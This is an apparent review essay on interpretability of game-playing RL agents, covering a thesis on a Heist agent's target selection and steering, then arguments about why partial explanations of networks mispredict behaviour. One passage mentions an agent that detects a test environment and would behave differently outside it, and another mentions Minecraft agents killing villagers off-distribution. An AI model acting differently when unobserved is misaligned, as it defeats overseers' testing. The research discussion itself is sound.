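The maze-solving mouse had 11 channels that tracked the cheese, the only object that brought it a reward. If that explanation carried over to similar games, an agent with several objects to collect might have separate channels for each. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises its author's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, which looked for such channels in an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game. The author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes master's research on the same subject with the same supervisor, Jonathan Shock.

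A full Heist level contains a blue, a green and a red key. The agent must collect them in that order to open the matching locks and reach a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, like Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, whereas the mouse's network has 15. The Heist agent trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of random levels.

To see how the agent chooses between targets, the author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but 93 percent of the time it took the blue key first. Like Langosco and colleagues' agent, which collected more keys than it had chests to open, it collected keys it did not need. Someone who knew the order of the keys in training could have guessed that it would take the blue key first without looking inside the network. An explanation would have to identify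 the 7 percent of cases in which the agent does something else to improve on that guess.

### The same channels for every object

The author replayed one walk through a T-shaped maze four times, changing only the object at the end, and averaged each channel's activations over the whole maze. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active every time, at a level that depended on the object. These layers had no separate channels for the blue key, the green key and so on.

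During the walk, a channel's average rose and fell in much the same way for all four objects. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. Correlation ignores differences in level, so averages of −6, −5 and −2 for one object correlate perfectly with averages of −4, −3 and 0 for another. The high correlations are weak evidence that the objects share channels, because the walls and the agent's movements were identical in all four runs. The steady gaps between the curves are more informative, though they might partly reflect the objects' colours.

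Someone relying on the maze study would have looked for a positive peak at each key and probably missed this pattern. The author suggests that networks may represent targets differently when they have several goals. But the two networks also differ in depth and training, so the number of goals may not be the reason.

The author also trained probes to identify the agent's current target and the direction in which it should move. The layers whose names begin with "fc" come after the convolutional ones and no longer have a separate activation for each position:

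| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The author concludes that the network first identifies the target and then works out how to reach it. The figures for direction support this only weakly, since direction can be read almost as well from conv3a as from fc2. The figures at both ends of the table are also puzzling. In conv1a, five channels each detect blue keys with over 90 percent accuracy, five others detect red keys and three detect the gem. A probe with access to all of these channels should not do worse than chance, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things. Direction should be easy to read in fc3, just before the network outputs a move, but it is unreadable there.

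In ordinary levels, the keys still on the screen reveal which one comes next, so the probe may have reached 99.3 percent accuracy by detecting which keys are left, without finding the agent's goal. A better test would be to steer the agent to the green key while the blue one is still there and check whether the probe's output changes too.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent that played Craftax, a survival game based on Crafter. Probes for the agent's possible goals did no better than a baseline, but transplanting a small share of weights changed the goal it pursued.

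### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting the level might change the target. The author tested this by adding the same number c to every activation h in a layer:

h′ = h + c

This simple edit, called offset steering, redirected the agent much more precisely than the other methods the author tried, including vectors like those that had worked on the mouse. The table shows results from the cross-shaped maze:

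| Layer | Offset | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. The gem was hardest to select in the later layers, with the best rate falling from 50 percent in conv1a to 3 percent in conv4a.

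The author acknowledges that it is difficult to know in advance which offset will lead to which object. In conv4a, a positive offset selects the green key and a negative one the red, while in conv2a a small positive offset selects the red. One reason may be that the edit does not target information about keys at all. If the next layer computes a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant b, the offset changes the sum to

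b + Σ w(h + c) = (b + Σ wh) + cΣw

Away from the edges of the maze, the edit therefore has the same effect as adding cΣw to the constant of each filter. Each filter's shift depends on the sum of its weights, which has no obvious connection with keys or gems. Someone could calculate all these shifts beforehand without knowing where the agent would go.

### Places still to visit

The author then followed the activations through whole episodes. Regions of strongly negative activation covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it jumped to near zero. In one episode, the average of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

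This pattern may explain why an offset can change the target. If the rise in channel 18 were spread evenly over three keys, each key would add about 3.9, so an offset of 4.8 would roughly imitate the stage when the agent has the blue key and needs the green one. Offsets of about 8 and 12 should likewise select the red key and the gem. But subtracting 5.8 selected the red key, even though this would take the channel below −18, lower than at the start of the episode. The author suggests that the signal might wrap around, but is unsure.

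The author also suggests that the red key is harder to select because the agent always collects it last of the three in training. That may contribute, but it does not make the red key impossible to select, since the offset in conv2a selected it 75 percent of the time.

It is also somewhat unclear what the negative activations do. The author says they mark regions the agent still has to visit, but also that they suppress future goals. If they mark a region, setting them to zero there should make the agent stay away, whereas if they suppress a goal, it should attract the agent.

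The author held the activations at zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze, and in every trial the agent went down the fourth, although nothing blocked the other three. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever object was in them. The edit therefore seems to act on places rather than on particular keys, and the result favours the description of negative activations as marks. The author calls the mechanism spatial gating.

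Removing channels from the edit one at a time left 13 of 32 that still kept the agent out of zeroed regions in every trial. Leaving out one more lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent. These 13 channels are sufficient for the edit, but other sets may work too, especially if several channels carry the same mark. The other 19 may still affect where the agent goes in normal play.

Zeroing a region may also erase more than the mark. If the same channels represent corridors, the agent may avoid the arm because the later layers no longer detect a path there. The agent would then behave as the author observed, but for a different reason.

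### Sparse autoencoders

Networks sometimes represent more features than they have channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. One channel can then respond to several unrelated things. If the Heist network did this, it might have a separate feature for each key even though no single channel was specific to one key.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such combinations. It converts the activations h at one position into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

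z = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + b′

Training adjusts E, D, b and b′ to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Here dᵢ is the pattern of activations that latent i adds. The SAE should therefore use only a few latents at a time, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable feature.

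The author trained five SAEs on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as channels. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the real activations, the agent performed at 99.6 percent of its original level for conv4a and 102 percent for conv3a. But the latents were no more specialised than the channels. A single latent could still redirect the agent to several different objects, depending on its strength.

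This is expected if the network really distinguishes objects by level. Suppose the blue key produces activations 2d and the green key 5d, where d is a pattern of length 1. A single latent can represent both, with a strength of 2 for blue and 5 for green. Giving each key its own latent would reduce neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty, so training does not favor separating them.

The author takes the SAE results as confirmation that the channels are shared. The results are consistent with that, but an SAE of this size could also reconstruct the layer without finding any new features. It could copy each channel with two latents, one for positive values and one for negative, and leave half its latents unused. The penalty discourages this only if it is strong enough. Counting the latents active at a typical position would help show whether the SAEs had merely copied the channels.

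### Edits outside the normal range

The comparison of channels with latents used a forked maze with an object at the end of each arm. Each edit held one channel or latent at a chosen value at a single position, and the recorded outcome was the object the agent then pursued. Different values of the same channel led the agent to different objects, which seems to support the idea that the channel's value identifies the target.

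However, most of the successful edits used values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author acknowledges that such edits exploit structure in the weights and do not reproduce what the network normally does.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a channel's activation x stays between 0 and 6 in normal play, and a later layer adds

max(0, x − 10)

to the logit for turning left. In normal play this is always 0. If a researcher sets x to 15, it adds 5 to the logit, and the agent will probably turn left. The connection is real, but the agent never uses it. Removing it would change nothing in any level the agent had played.

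Extreme values can also exaggerate a slight influence. If the later layer instead adds 0.05x, the channel normally contributes at most 0.3 to the logit, too little to overcome a lead of 1 for turning right. At x = 40 it contributes 2, so the agent turns left. In both cases, anyone who predicted ordinary play from the successful edit would greatly overestimate the channel's importance.

Zeroing is better evidence in Heist because the channels approach zero by themselves once the agent has collected an object, whereas zero may be an unusual value in many other networks. But even in Heist, the edit can create an unusual combination of activations. It removes the marks around a key while the key is still on the screen, and in normal play those marks disappear when the key does.

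Offset steering is harder to judge. An offset of 4.8 would move channel 18 from −12.6 to −7.8, which is within the range it covers during an episode. The same offset would push a channel that normally varies between −1 and 1 far outside its range. The author acknowledges that offsets may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses to select targets.

Activation patching could test spatial gating with values from real play. A researcher could take two screens that are identical except that the first has the blue key and the second doesn't. Copying the activations around the key's position from the second screen into the first would remove the mark but keep the corridor. If spatial gating works as described, the agent should then ignore the blue key and go for the green one. If it still goes for the blue key, zeroing may have worked by hiding the corridor.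 Copying in the other direction should send the agent to the empty square where the key used to be. The researcher could write down these predictions before running the agent, and correct predictions would be much harder to explain away than a successful edit at an extreme value.

### Other training runs

The study covers one small network in one game, and most of the results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Spatial gating also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The list of 13 channels may therefore be out of date after more training, even if the general explanation still holds.

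Separate training runs can produce agents that behave even more differently. *MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) compares several similarly trained versions of a Minecraft agent based on VPT, the agent that attacked villagers under leaves. Several attention heads kept their known roles in the new agents, and the agents were about equally capable at familiar tasks. Yet in one off-distribution setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent. Agents from the study's "single bit-flip" setting differed in behaviour almost as much as agents with entirely different random starting weights and data.

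## General arguments about why partial explanations mispredict

Similarly trained agents can behave differently, as the Minecraft agents did. A single trained network can also have many explanations that all pass the same tests. If those explanations imply different behaviour in a new situation, the tests give no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation. They borrowed the concept from statistics of identifiability, where a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. They studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

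An exhaustive search over ways of deleting neurons and connections found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 ways to label its neurons with logic gates that matched their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two recipes for building XOR from simpler gates. For each recipe, they looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results and replaced their activations with those from another input. If the recipe was right, the output should change as the recipe predicted. Both recipes passed this test perfectly, at 159 locations in total.

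Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. A game-playing agent must do far more than compute XOR, which may rule out some explanations, but its network is also far larger.

These counts make the problem for forecasting look larger than it is. Apart from a little noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and all of these explanations give the right output for all four. Their forecasts can differ only on other kinds of input.

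A hypothetical agent opens a door when exactly one of two lamps is lit. Each lamp has a brightness of 0 when off and 1 when on. One explanation is that the agent adds the two brightnesses and opens the door if the total is between 0.5 and 1.5. Another is that it opens the door if the brightnesses differ by more than 0.5.

| Brightness of the lamps | Forecast from the total | Forecast from the difference |
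|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Closed | Closed |
| 1 and 0 | Open | Open |
| 1 and 1 | Closed | Closed |
| 2 and 0 | Closed | Open |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Open | Closed |

Testing both explanations on a million levels with ordinary lamps could reveal no difference between them, but a single level with an extra-bright lamp would show that at least one is wrong.

Better interventions can narrow the choice between competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If researchers test an explanation by zeroing everything it leaves out, "only A matters" and "only B matters" both pass. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the network output 1, which refutes "only B matters", and doing the same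 with B refutes "only A matters". In a large network, however, a backup part may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention will reveal it.

The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three small language models that answered two-step questions. In one question, the first step is to identify the hero of *The Lion King*, Simba, and the second is to get from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the hero made the model prefer "Simba". Such edits worked in 28 of 32 cases, while edits to random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preferred answer.

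This is weaker evidence of rival explanations than it seems. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so the two subsets may be interchangeable parts of one mechanism. The same neurons had much weaker effects on other questions, which is a more serious problem for forecasting.

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the answer, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but it would not help anyone predict which city the model would name.

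### Whether the explanation has to be unique

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that several explanations must exist because people can describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and notes that a circuit is trivially an explanation of itself. For example, "the mouse goes to the cheese" and a list of the mouse's turns can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level of detail, and these conflicted on which gates the network uses or where they are.

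Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a unique ideal explanation exists, consisting of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent. They may be right, but researchers still need evidence that distinguishes this explanation from rival explanations, and the experiments on XOR show that two widely used kinds of evidence may not do so.

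A more practical reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. For forecasting, this is correct whenever the surviving explanations give the same prediction for the new situation. In the lamp example, either explanation works until someone changes the brightness.

### Explanations that stop matching the network

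All the surviving explanations may also be wrong about a new input because they leave out something that matters only there. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured this directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Then they simplified part of each model, as researchers often do to make models easier to interpret, and compared the simplified version with the original.

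One simplification reduced the activations that control attention to four dimensions. The simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. Another simplification, which let the model attend to only one position at a time, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Explanations based on these simplifications would have underestimated the original model in the first case and overestimated it in the second. Both simplifications matched the original well on familiar patterns, so testing on those patterns would not have revealed either error.

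Internal evidence can still improve forecasts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Features that played a causal role in the models' behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to causal role. The method predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what the model will do when it is wrong. It also requires running the network on the new input, as does reading the Sokoban agent's plan.

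### Errors over a whole game

A game consists of many actions, so even rare errors can add up. Suppose an explanation predicts each action correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it predicts all n actions correctly is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for a game of 100 actions and 0.7 percent for one of 500. To predict all 100 actions with 95 percent probability, it would need to predict each action correctly about 99.95 percent of the time.

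Part of this limit comes from randomness in the agent's choices. If an agent samples its actions and the most likely one has a 99 percent chance at each step, even someone who knows its policy exactly can predict every action in a 100-step game only 37 percent of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. An explanation that is wrong throughout one game in 100 and perfect in the others also gets 99 percent of actions right, but it predicts 99 percent of games correctly. Errors can also cause further errors. Someone forecasting a whole game has to predict each action from the position they expect at that point, so after one mistake they may be predicting actions for a position that never occurs. Researchers have little direct evidence about how errors build up because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, most mechanistic work concerns a single time step.

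Many errors are harmless, or the agent's later actions cancel them out. A CoinRun agent can jump slightly earlier than expected and still reach the same wall. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of leaving the predicted path at each step and, once off it, a 20 percent chance of returning at each step. In the long run, it is off the path only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 4.8 percent, of the time. A forecast of its position at step 100 is then right about 95 percent of the time, although a forecast of all 100 steps is right only about 37 percent of the time.

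Outcomes can be easier to predict than moves. A reader named Erik, commenting on the online essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that "it's going to win". This forecast is easy because AlphaZero's goal is known. By contrast, knowing that a CoinRun agent is skilled isn't enough to predict whether it will head for the coin or the wall.

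In some games, a single move can also decide the outcome, such as a bad push in Sokoban or the turn at a maze junction. As with the path scores for the steered mouse, a high average over all actions can hide failure at the decisive one. If an explanation predicts 29 corridor steps correctly but is right only half the time at the one junction, it predicts 98.3 percent of actions correctly on average, but only half of the outcomes.

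### Predicting an agent without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the steps in between, but a computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut. The essay's author thinks ecosystems are often irreducible and advanced AI agents probably will be too. If so, even complete knowledge of a network would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because a small unforeseen difference in the environment could change how everything unfolds. Simplified models could still give reliable forecasts, but only of a few broad features.

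The claim that AI agents are irreducible rests on an analogy with biology, not a proof. One reader, Beth, objected that the argument would also make people unpredictable, though knowing someone's goals and habits clearly helps predict what they will do. Another pointed out that predictability is a matter of degree. Forecasts in unfamiliar conditions are often weak in ecology and strong in chemistry, and interpretability could turn out like either. The author largely accepted that coarse forecasts are useful, but doubted that examining a network's internals would produce them quickly enough.

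Game-playing agents offer some evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The regression for the maze-solving mouse predicted most of the mouse's choices in new mazes without running it in them, though the regression relied on records of behaviour, as the author would expect. The Sokoban study is a better counterexample because the forecast that the agent would sometimes prefer a longer route was based on the network's internals. This is close to Erik's proposal to use detailed knowledge of a network to make a coarse prediction.

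As with the Sokoban agent's plans, running the agent is often simpler when a trial is safe and takes few resources. But a trial run can mislead if, as in an example Erik mentions, the agent checks whether it is still in a test environment and would behave very differently outside it.

### Complexity and unusual cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions rather than a few separable parts. The most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, they say, engineers could probably replace the model with something much simpler. Any explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out many unusual cases, where the risks often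 lie.

An explanation can answer one question without being able to replace the network, so the argument about size is too strong. The regression for the mouse uses only a few numbers and predicts which goal the mouse pursues, but it could not steer the mouse down a single corridor. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even for the small Sokoban network, the most detailed account leaves out channels that seem to matter on harder levels.

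Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and these components worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

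Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. This may be easier in large networks, but it doesn't solve the problem of predicting what a network will do in new situations. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, which are patterns of this kind, often work worse on tasks that differ somewhat from the ones researchers used to find them.

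Many interpretability researchers have accepted part of this criticism. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims for complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which uses partial knowledge for specific tasks. Complete accounts still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and even these may later prove incomplete. In 2023, one team proposed an explanation of networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups (systems of elements, such as rotations, that combine by fixed rules). Another team called it incomplete in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both teams' explanations were incomplete.

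The pragmatic approach is easier to defend, but people still have to learn something from partial knowledge that they can't learn from behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues note that automated agents investigating other models have not yet clearly benefited from current mechanistic tools.

### Explanations that can fail

Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses about networks as conclusions. They propose testing how well each hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a similar requirement in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under their definition, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe how one step causes the next, and be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong.

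Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the right outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to specify what the activations at each layer should be so that researchers can compare them with the real ones. If the lamp agent adds the two brightnesses, some activation inside it should be twice as high with both lamps lit as with one. If none is, the explanation is false even though it predicts the door correctly. But they define explanatory faithfulness for a given range of inputs, so an explanation can match every activation in ordinary levels and still fail in a new one.

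*Position* (2026) therefore calls for tests on changed inputs that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such test. Joshi and colleagues suggest a related criterion, that the features themselves should stay the same across different settings, so a coin detector that responds only to coins beside a wall would fail.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a check against false discoveries. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The equivalent check for a neural network is to apply the same method to copies with random weights. If k of B random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

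p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer of a language model, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The look-ahead probe for Leela did far better than its random counterpart, so it passes a simple version of this check. The check can show that a network has learned something, but not that an explanation of the network will hold on new inputs.

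Testing whether an explanation predicts behavior requires a forecast made before the experiment. Psychologists began registering their analyses in advance after many published findings turned out to be false, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers do the same. The maze researchers had already invited forecasts of some of their results. "The agent values the coin" is too vague to test this way. A usable forecast would be that the agent will collect the coin in at least 70 percent of levels where it is on a ledge one jump above the usual route. Someone who has seen only the agent's play should forecast the same levels, so that comparing the two forecasts shows how much the explanation improves prediction.

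Overall accuracy can be a misleading score when the behaviour is rare. Leela's network forgets about 4.5 percent of ordinary puzzles, so a forecaster who always predicts that it won't forget is right 95.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who used an explanation to identify half of the forgotten puzzles, with no false alarms, would score only about 2 percentage points higher. Counting the forgotten puzzles each forecaster identified and the false alarms each raised would be more informative.

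Researchers who register their forecasts still have to choose which unfamiliar situations to include. Comparing rival explanations can help, because at least one must be wrong about any level where their forecasts differ. For the lamp agent, those are the levels with unusually bright or dim lamps, which researchers would have had little reason to build while considering only one explanation.
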